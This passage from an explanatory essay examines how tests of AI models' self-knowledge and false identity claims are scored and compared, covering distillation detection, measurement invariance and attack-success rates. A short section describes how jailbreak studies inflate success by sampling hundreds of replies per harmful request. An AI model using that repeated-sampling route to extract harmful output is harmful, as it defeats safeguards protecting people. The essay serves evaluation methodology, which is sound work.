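Web text alone can also give a model a default guess. iFlytek offered a version of this explanation when its Spark model seemed to name OpenAI as its developer, saying that companies often train on the same public data. In the ZenMux results, Claude Opus 4.8's most common wrong answer was DeepSeek. The more likely reason seems to be that Chinese web pages about AI assistants often discuss DeepSeek, though Anthropic may have trained Claude on DeepSeek's replies. Models also share defaults unrelated to identity, such as the common answers to Parikh's one-word questions.

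In their 2024 study of 27 models, Li and colleagues compared the outputs of the seven that gave wrong names for themselves with those of other models. They found clear differences, ruled out copying, and concluded that the wrong names were hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model makes up. The differences are good evidence that no company was running another's model under a new name. They are much weaker evidence against distillation, because a model trained on another's replies can still produce different outputs. Training on a few thousand conversations might pass on a name and leave most other behaviour unchanged.

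The absence of wrong names is also weak evidence, because a developer can remove another model's name from the training data or teach the new model its own name afterwards. In the ZenMux results, Kimi K2.6 named Moonshot in 99.7% of its answers and Kimi K3.1 Pro did so every time. If earlier Kimi models did learn from Claude, these correct answers show only that Moonshot has since taught its models their own name. Krishna and Jain report a sharp fall in false claims between successive Kimi and Qwen versions. The same two explanations apply to that fall, and Krishna and Jain also suggest that identity training improved.

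Rawat and colleagues look for distillation without asking the model who it is. They take text from each possible teacher and measure how predictable it is to the suspected student and to an earlier version of the student. For one piece of text, the score is

f = ℓ(earlier version) − ℓ(student)

where ℓ is the average negative log-probability per token, so a lower ℓ means that the model finds the text easier to predict. Suppose ℓ for text from teacher A falls from 2.0 to 1.6 between the two versions, and ℓ for text from teacher B falls from 1.5 to 1.4. The student finds B's text easier, but so did the earlier version. The larger change is for A, which is therefore the more likely teacher. Because both versions have probably read much of the same web text, the comparison cancels much of what any model would have picked up from it.

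To check the method, Rawat and colleagues trained small models on replies from three known teachers and kept the 19 that improved. The method identified the right teacher for all 19 from four candidates. Without the earlier version for comparison, predictability identified the right teacher for 28.6% of the students taught by a Llama model and for none of the others. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, the method's best match was DeepSeek-R1.

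The method has not shown where most wrong names come from. Rawat and colleagues mainly tested students with a single teacher in the last stage of training, whereas a commercial model may have learned from several teachers at several stages. The method also requires the probabilities that the student assigns to a text, which many closed endpoints don't return, and an earlier version of the student that did not learn from the same teacher. If every earlier Kimi model had already learned from Claude, comparing two of them could miss Claude's influence altogether.

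## When scores of different models can be compared

Testers usually score models in order to say that one knows more about itself than another. If model A scores 80% on a test of self-knowledge and model B scores 70%, that conclusion follows only if five things are true:

- Both scores measure the same kind of knowledge.
- The questions are equally hard for both models.
- Both models answer under the same conditions.
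- Missing answers affect both scores in the same way.
- The tester marks both sets of replies by the same rule.

Giving every model the same chemistry questions and grading them with the same answer key removes much of the difficulty of comparing their scores. When each model has its own answer key, the same question can be easy for one model and hard for another, and some models may not be asked it at all.

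### Equal knowledge and unequal chances

Psychologists have the same difficulty when they compare groups of people. Their condition for a fair comparison is measurement equivalence, or measurement invariance. People with the same amount of a trait must have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to:

P(x | θ, g) = P(x | θ)

where x is the answer, θ the trait and g the group. Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Measurement Invariance*, warn that researchers often compare group averages without meeting this condition. They mention a study of soldiers who reported symptoms of post-traumatic stress before and after serving in Afghanistan or Iraq. The thresholds between one answer and the next had shifted, so a comparison of the two sets of scores was virtually impossible. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*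 (2025) applies the same condition to language models that take human personality tests.

A single question breaks the condition if equally able members of two groups have different chances of passing it. Psychologists call this differential item functioning. *Child development with the D-score* gives the example of climbing stairs, where a child who grew up around stairs is more likely to pass than an equally developed child who did not. *Score‐based tests for parameter instability in ordinal factor models* distinguishes this from "impact", a real difference in ability between the groups.

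"Which company developed you?" is easier for some models than for others that have learned just as much about themselves. Suppose two models have learned their own names and nothing else about themselves. The one named DeepSeek can answer correctly by repeating its name, because its developer has the same name, but the one named Kimi can't, because its developer is Moonshot AI. The first scores 100% on this question and the second may score zero. The question is also easier for a model whose developer is a popular default guess, and correcting the score for guessing deals only with this last advantage.

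How much equivalence a tester needs depends on the claim. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* describes three levels, each stricter than the one before:

| Level | What must be the same in every group | What a tester can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The questions that measure the trait | Not yet the scores |
| Metric | Also how much the answers change as the trait increases | Changes and relationships |
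| Scalar | Also the expected answer at a given level of the trait | Average scores |

"A knows more about itself than B" is a claim about average scores, so it needs all three levels. "A gained more than B when the prompt stated the model's name" is a claim about changes in scores, so it can still be valid if the questions are easier for A throughout.

To detect differential item functioning, a tester can fit a regression to the answers:

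log-odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁·θ + b₂·g + b₃·θ·g

If the last two terms help to predict the answers once ability is in the equation, the question works differently in the two groups. But this test needs many members in each group and a fair measure of θ. With per-model keys, each model is its own group, and the only measure of θ comes from other questions that may have the same flaw. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), a study of benchmarks in several languages, describes a similar problem: the usual test requires groups matched on ability, but ability is hard to define separately from language when language itself affects how well models perform.

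### What happens to rankings when some questions favour a family

With ordinary benchmarks, where one key serves every model, researchers can measure how much such questions matter. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, had question-by-question results for thousands of models from five families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma. They modelled the log-odds of a correct answer as

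ability term + easiness of the question + family effect

The family effect is what remains when a family does better or worse on a question than its general ability would predict. For each benchmark, Zheng and Yang kept the half of the questions with the smallest differences between families, preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty. They chose the questions using one half of the publishers and rescored the models of the other half. Then they looked at pairs of models from different families whose original scores were within one percentage point of each other, and counted how often the order reversed. Random halves of the same benchmarks provided a comparison:

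| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on questions with small family effects | Reversed on random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BBH | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On four of the five benchmarks, removing the family-dependent questions reversed far more near-ties than removing questions at random. Family effects don't account for all of these reversals, because near-ties within a family also reversed about 10 points more often than chance would explain. The overall ranking barely changed, since only 2.5% to 4.2% of all comparisons between families reversed and no family gained consistently across benchmarks.

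A large gap between two models can persist despite considerable differential item functioning, but a gap of less than a point often won't. Van De Schoot and colleagues note that exact equivalence rarely holds between groups of people, and that statisticians have developed methods that tolerate small differences. Nobody knows whether the differences between models are small on self-knowledge tests. Family effects are probably larger than on these benchmarks, because self-knowledge tests have dozens of questions rather than between 1,267 and 14,042, and their correct answers vary with the model.

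### Rates that share a name but count different things

Krishna and Jain, whose test of false identities covers 16 models, call their measure an attack success rate. In security testing, where the term comes from, it usually means the share of harmful requests that an attacker gets a model to fulfil. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), which Krishna and Jain cite, sets out when such rates can be compared.

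Chouldechova and colleagues treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity and propose two conditions for comparing rates. The underlying quantities must be worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. They illustrate the first condition with a medical example in which 65% of patients on a new drug survive for two years and 40% of patients on the old drug survive for three. Comparing these rates is unfair however large the samples are, because the rates cover different lengths of time.

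Published research contains comparisons of this kind. One study reported that its method of attack succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to a Llama 2 model, against 31% for an older method. The new method generated 392 replies to each request under different settings and picked the most promising one, while the older method got a single reply. If a request succeeds only once in a hundred tries, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is

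1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a high temperature. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. The best of 17 attack methods in another study had scored 88% on that model, though with a different grader. Much of the attacks' apparent strength may have come from repeated attempts.

The second condition can fail because of the grader, even if it is equally accurate for both models. If α is the true rate of some behaviour, the rate that a grader reports is on average

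TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

TPR is the share of real cases that the grader catches, and FPR is the share of other replies that it flags by mistake. In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, two models each misbehave in exactly half their replies, and the grader classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. For the first model, TPR is 76% and FPR is 16%, so the measured rate of misbehavior is 46%. For the second, TPR is 90% and FPR is 30%, so the measured rate is 60%, and the 14-point gap comes entirely from the grader's errors.

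In practice, graders sometimes make more mistakes with one model than with others. Two graders often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of behaving safely for harmful behaviour, but rarely made that mistake with other models. In a test of self-knowledge, one model's habit of mentioning its competitors might confuse a grader. Without human labels for Krishna and Jain's study, nobody can check whether their grader treated all 16 models alike.

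Chouldechova and colleagues also ask whether test questions measure what they are meant to measure. One set of "harmful" requests included a question about tips for using adult dating apps. Some of Krishna and Jain's prompts are open to a similar objection. In one, the user asks which people they would end up "politely blaming for how articulate you are". A truthful model could name the writers of its training text, or the researchers elsewhere who invented its architecture. Four of Gemma 4's seven direct false claims were replies to this prompt.

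### When the same settings give different conditions

Krishna and Jain sent their prompts through OpenRouter with the same temperature for every model. They don't mention fixing the hosting company, so other conditions may have differed. When Parikh compared 96 endpoints with other hosts of the same models, 22 gave significantly different answers, though 18 of those 22 still matched the model they advertised. One reason is that reasoning settings differ between endpoints. Of 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 used reasoning on nearly every call, three never did, and one did on 38% of calls. Two testers could therefore both report results for "DeepSeek V4 Flash" after testing it in different modes.

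The procedure can also differ between models. Krishna and Jain ask follow-up questions only of models that evade the first question, and each follow-up is more direct than the last. An evasive model therefore gets more questions than a forthcoming one, and has more chances to make a false claim or correct itself. Following up is a reasonable way to get an answer, but it makes the rate depend partly on how a model responds to follow-up questions.

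### How a model can lead after answering worse

Missing questions can reverse a ranking. Imagine a test with five questions about identity and five about architecture. The weights of model A are public, so the tester can write a key for all ten. The developer of model B has not disclosed its architecture, so the tester drops those questions, which is one of the usual ways to handle undisclosed facts:

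| | Identity | Architecture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Model B | 4 of 5 | dropped | 4 of 5 (80%) |

B leads A by 80% to 70%, although A did better on the identity questions, the only kind both models answered. A's total is the average of 100% on identity and 40% on architecture, while B's is just its identity score. B wasn't asked the architecture questions, which were hard, because its developer kept the answers private.

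B would have scored between 40% and 90% on the full test, depending on how many architecture questions it got right. Three correct answers to those questions would have tied it with A, so the results can't determine which model would have scored higher. Psychologists would say the test lacks even configural equivalence. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* notes that researchers cannot compare scale scores if different sets of questions measure a trait in different groups.

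The identity scores alone don't show that A knows more about its identity either. With only five questions, the 95% interval for A's underlying rate runs from 48% to 100%, and B's runs from 28% to over 99%. The reversal shows that B's lead isn't evidence that B is better, and a longer test would be needed to find out which model is.

### False identities in sixteen models

Krishna and Jain's study has the same problem on a larger scale. Its strict rate, the share of conversations in which a model directly claims a false identity, ranges from 0% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 82% for MiniMax-M2.5. Models that can read images had ten conversations on each of 12 prompts, 120 in all. Three of those prompts include a picture, so text-only models had 90 conversations.

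Krishna and Jain also publish a rate for each prompt, which makes it possible to rescore the models on the nine prompts they all received:

| Model | Conversations | Strict rate, all prompts | Nine text prompts | Three image prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 90 | 82% | 82% | – |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 120 | 74% | 69% | 90% |
| GLM-4.5 | 90 | 72% | 72% | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | 120 | 61% | 62% | 57% |
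| Qwen3.6-Plus | 120 | 14% | 1% | 53% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 120 | 11% | 8% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90 | 1% | 1% | – |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 120 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all prompts, Qwen3.5-Plus made more false claims than GLM-4.5, but on the shared prompts it made fewer, 62 against 65 in 90 conversations. That difference is too small to rank the two models, but it reverses the published order. Qwen3.6-Plus seems to be 13 points worse than Llama 3.3 70B across all prompts, but on the shared prompts each model made one false claim. The other 16 false claims from Qwen3.6-Plus came from the image prompts, which Llama never received.

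The image prompts may not measure the same thing as the others. One asks the model to complete partial words using clues in a picture and then say which company developed it. A model could give a false answer because it doesn't know its developer, or because it treats the picture as the source of the answer. If Qwen3.6-Plus misreads the puzzle, its 14% score partly reflects how well it solves puzzles.

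### What the falls between versions show

The largest changes in the table are between versions of the same model. The strict rate fell from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. These comparisons are sounder than those between companies because the versions in each pair share a developer, country and family name, so their answer keys differ only in the version number. Both versions also received all 12 prompts.

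The falls are unlikely to be due to chance. Ten conversations that start from the same prompt tend to go the same way, so each prompt should count as one observation. The 95% interval is then about 31 to 69 points for Kimi's fall and 34 to 86 points for Qwen's, both far from zero. Treating all 120 conversations as independent would make Kimi's interval too narrow, at roughly 40 to 60 points. Kimi's rate fell on 11 of the 12 prompts and stayed at zero on the other.

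It is less clear that the newer versions know more about themselves, because a model can also lower its rate by learning to avoid the question. The lenient rate, which adds indirect false claims, at least sets an upper limit on correct answers:

| Model | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Possible share of correct identifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 61% | 69% | 0% to 31% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11% | 13% | 0% to 87% |
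| Qwen3.5-Plus | 74% | 92% | 0% to 8% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 14% | 16% | 0% to 84% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0% | 0% | 0% to 100% |

A high rate is much more informative than a low one about how often a model identified itself correctly. Qwen3.5-Plus can have done so in at most 8% of its conversations, whereas Grok's score is consistent with any share of correct answers. Kimi's share probably rose, since Kimi K2.6 named Moonshot almost every time in ZenMux's tests with direct questions, but these figures alone don't show a rise. Krishna and Jain could settle the matter by publishing the number of correct identifications for each model, which their grader has already recorded.

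Even if correct answers did rise, the cause could be better identity training, easier questions, or both. A newer model's training text probably contains more web pages about its own family, so it could learn its name and developer from them without special training.

### Counting models that were wrong at least once

Some surveys report how many models gave a false name at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues warn about this "at least one success" rate, which rises with the number of answers. If a model gives a false name in 1% of its answers and the errors are independent, the smaller OpenRouter survey, with 56 answers, has about a 43% chance of recording a false name, and the larger one, with 320, has a 96% chance. In Krishna and Jain's study, the chance for the same model would be 60% with 90 conversations and 70% with 120, so counting the models that never gave a false name would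 favor text-only models, which had fewer conversations.

Real errors are not independent, so the result can depend more on which questions are asked than on how many. For example, a model might give a wrong name every time it is asked one particular Chinese prompt from the larger survey, and never otherwise. That survey repeats each prompt five times, so it would always record five errors in 320 answers, or 1.6%. A survey without that prompt would record none, however often it repeated the others.

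A record without errors also needs an interval. If a model makes no false claims in n independent conversations, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n. For Grok's 120 conversations the limit is 2.5%, and for a text-only model with 90 it would be 3.3%. But Grok faced only 12 different prompts. If the question is how many prompts of this general kind would make it claim a false identity, n is 12 and the limit is 22%.

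### Reporting scores that readers can compare

The simplest remedy for missing questions is to compare models only on questions that all of them received. Li and colleagues did this in *AwarenessBench* when they compared language models with people. They left out two groups of questions that don't make sense for humans and rescored the models on the rest. This made the comparison fairer, but the two groups were half of the benchmark's section on self-awareness, so the comparison with people covers only the other half of what the benchmark means by self-awareness.

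Restricting the comparison to shared questions has a similar drawback for self-knowledge tests. Any comparison that includes a closed model has to leave out the architecture questions. Testers can reduce the loss by comparing models in pairs, which lets them still use all ten questions for two open-weight models. However, the pairwise results may not form a single ranking.

A tester should also report separate scores for identity, architecture, limits and capabilities. A model can give its name correctly but get its training cutoff wrong, and a total score doesn't show which answer was right. Totals on ordinary benchmarks hide similar differences. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) examined 1,348 language models on 5,761 reasoning questions. Two of them, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven correct answers overall, but one was better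 at putting adjectives in order and the other at deducing the order of three objects. Separate scores are each based on fewer questions, so their intervals are wider and some apparent strengths will be due to luck.

Within one model, many of the problems cancel out. Suppose that a model's score is its knowledge θ plus an amount δ that reflects how easy its key happens to be. If the tester changes the prompt but not the questions, the difference between the two scores is

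(θ₂ + δ) − (θ₁ + δ) = θ₂ − θ₁

and the easiness of the key drops out. Testing a model with and without a statement of its identity, as in the four-prompt design, is a contrast of this kind. Comparing the contrasts of two models is riskier, because a model that starts at 95% can gain at most five points. The cancellation also fails if the new prompt makes the key easier, for instance by mentioning the developer's name.

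For each score, readers need the number of questions, the number of repetitions and an interval that treats repeated answers to one prompt as related. They also need the counts of correct, false and evasive replies, so they can calculate whichever rate they prefer. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend publishing the grader's error rates for each model separately. Checking 100 replies by hand for each of 16 models would mean reading 1,600 replies, which is a lot of work but less than reading every conversation. Without that check, readers can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from the models or the grading.

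### The case for a single total

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to publish a single combined score. People choosing a model have to make one decision, and if the tester doesn't combine the scores, they will do it themselves, probably less carefully. Separate scores also let a developer whose model does badly on nine measures advertise only the tenth. And an average over many questions is less sensitive to luck than any of its parts.

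*AwarenessBench* is the most relevant example. Its total is the average of four section scores, for metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness, and each section score is the average of its parts:

S = ¼ · Σ (average of the parts in each section)

Self-awareness has four parts, which test whether a model knows which questions it can answer, rejects impossible claims about itself, recognises its own text, and gives stable answers about its preferences. None of these depends on what a developer has disclosed, so every model takes the whole test and missing questions can't reverse the ranking.

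The results also give some support to using a total score. Li and colleagues found that the scores of 18 models had a standard deviation of 6.8 to 9.6 points in each section and 6.5 points overall. An average nearly always varies less than its parts, though Li and colleagues take the smaller overall figure as a warning that totals hide differences. If the four sections were uncorrelated, a standard deviation of about 8 in each would give only about 4 overall. The observed 6.5 suggests that models that do well in one section tend to do well in the others, with an average correlation of very roughly 0.5, which makes adding the sections together more reasonable.

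The support is weaker inside the self-awareness section. Models with higher totals tended to have less stable stated preferences. The part about which questions a model can answer also isn't equally hard for all models, because "No" counts as correct whenever the model gets the question wrong. If two models always say "No", one that gets 10% of the questions right scores 90% and one that gets half of them right scores 50%, although neither has shown any knowledge of which questions it can answer.

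The choice of weights also affects the ranking. The four sections have equal weight, but metacognition has three parts and self-awareness has four, so each part of metacognition counts for a twelfth of the total and each part of self-awareness for a sixteenth. The ability to track one's own reasoning therefore counts a third more than the ability to recognise one's own writing, and nothing about language models justifies that difference. Equal section weights are at least easy to understand, and Li and colleagues publish the scores for all the parts, so readers can apply other weights.

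A self-knowledge total can be useful if every model answered the same questions, the tester fixed the weights before seeing the results, and the separate scores appear next to it. The tester can then show how much the ranking depends on the weights. If one model leads on every kind of fact, it leads under any weights, and the total adds nothing to the comparison. Otherwise there is a weight at which the two models tie. Suppose that one model scores 90% on identity and 40% on capabilities, while another scores 70% and 60%. If identity has weight w and capabilities have the rest, the totals are equal when

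90w + 40(1 − w) = 70w + 60(1 − w)

which gives w = ½. The first model is the better choice for a company that mainly needs its assistant to say correctly what it is, and the second for one that needs it to know which tasks to refuse.
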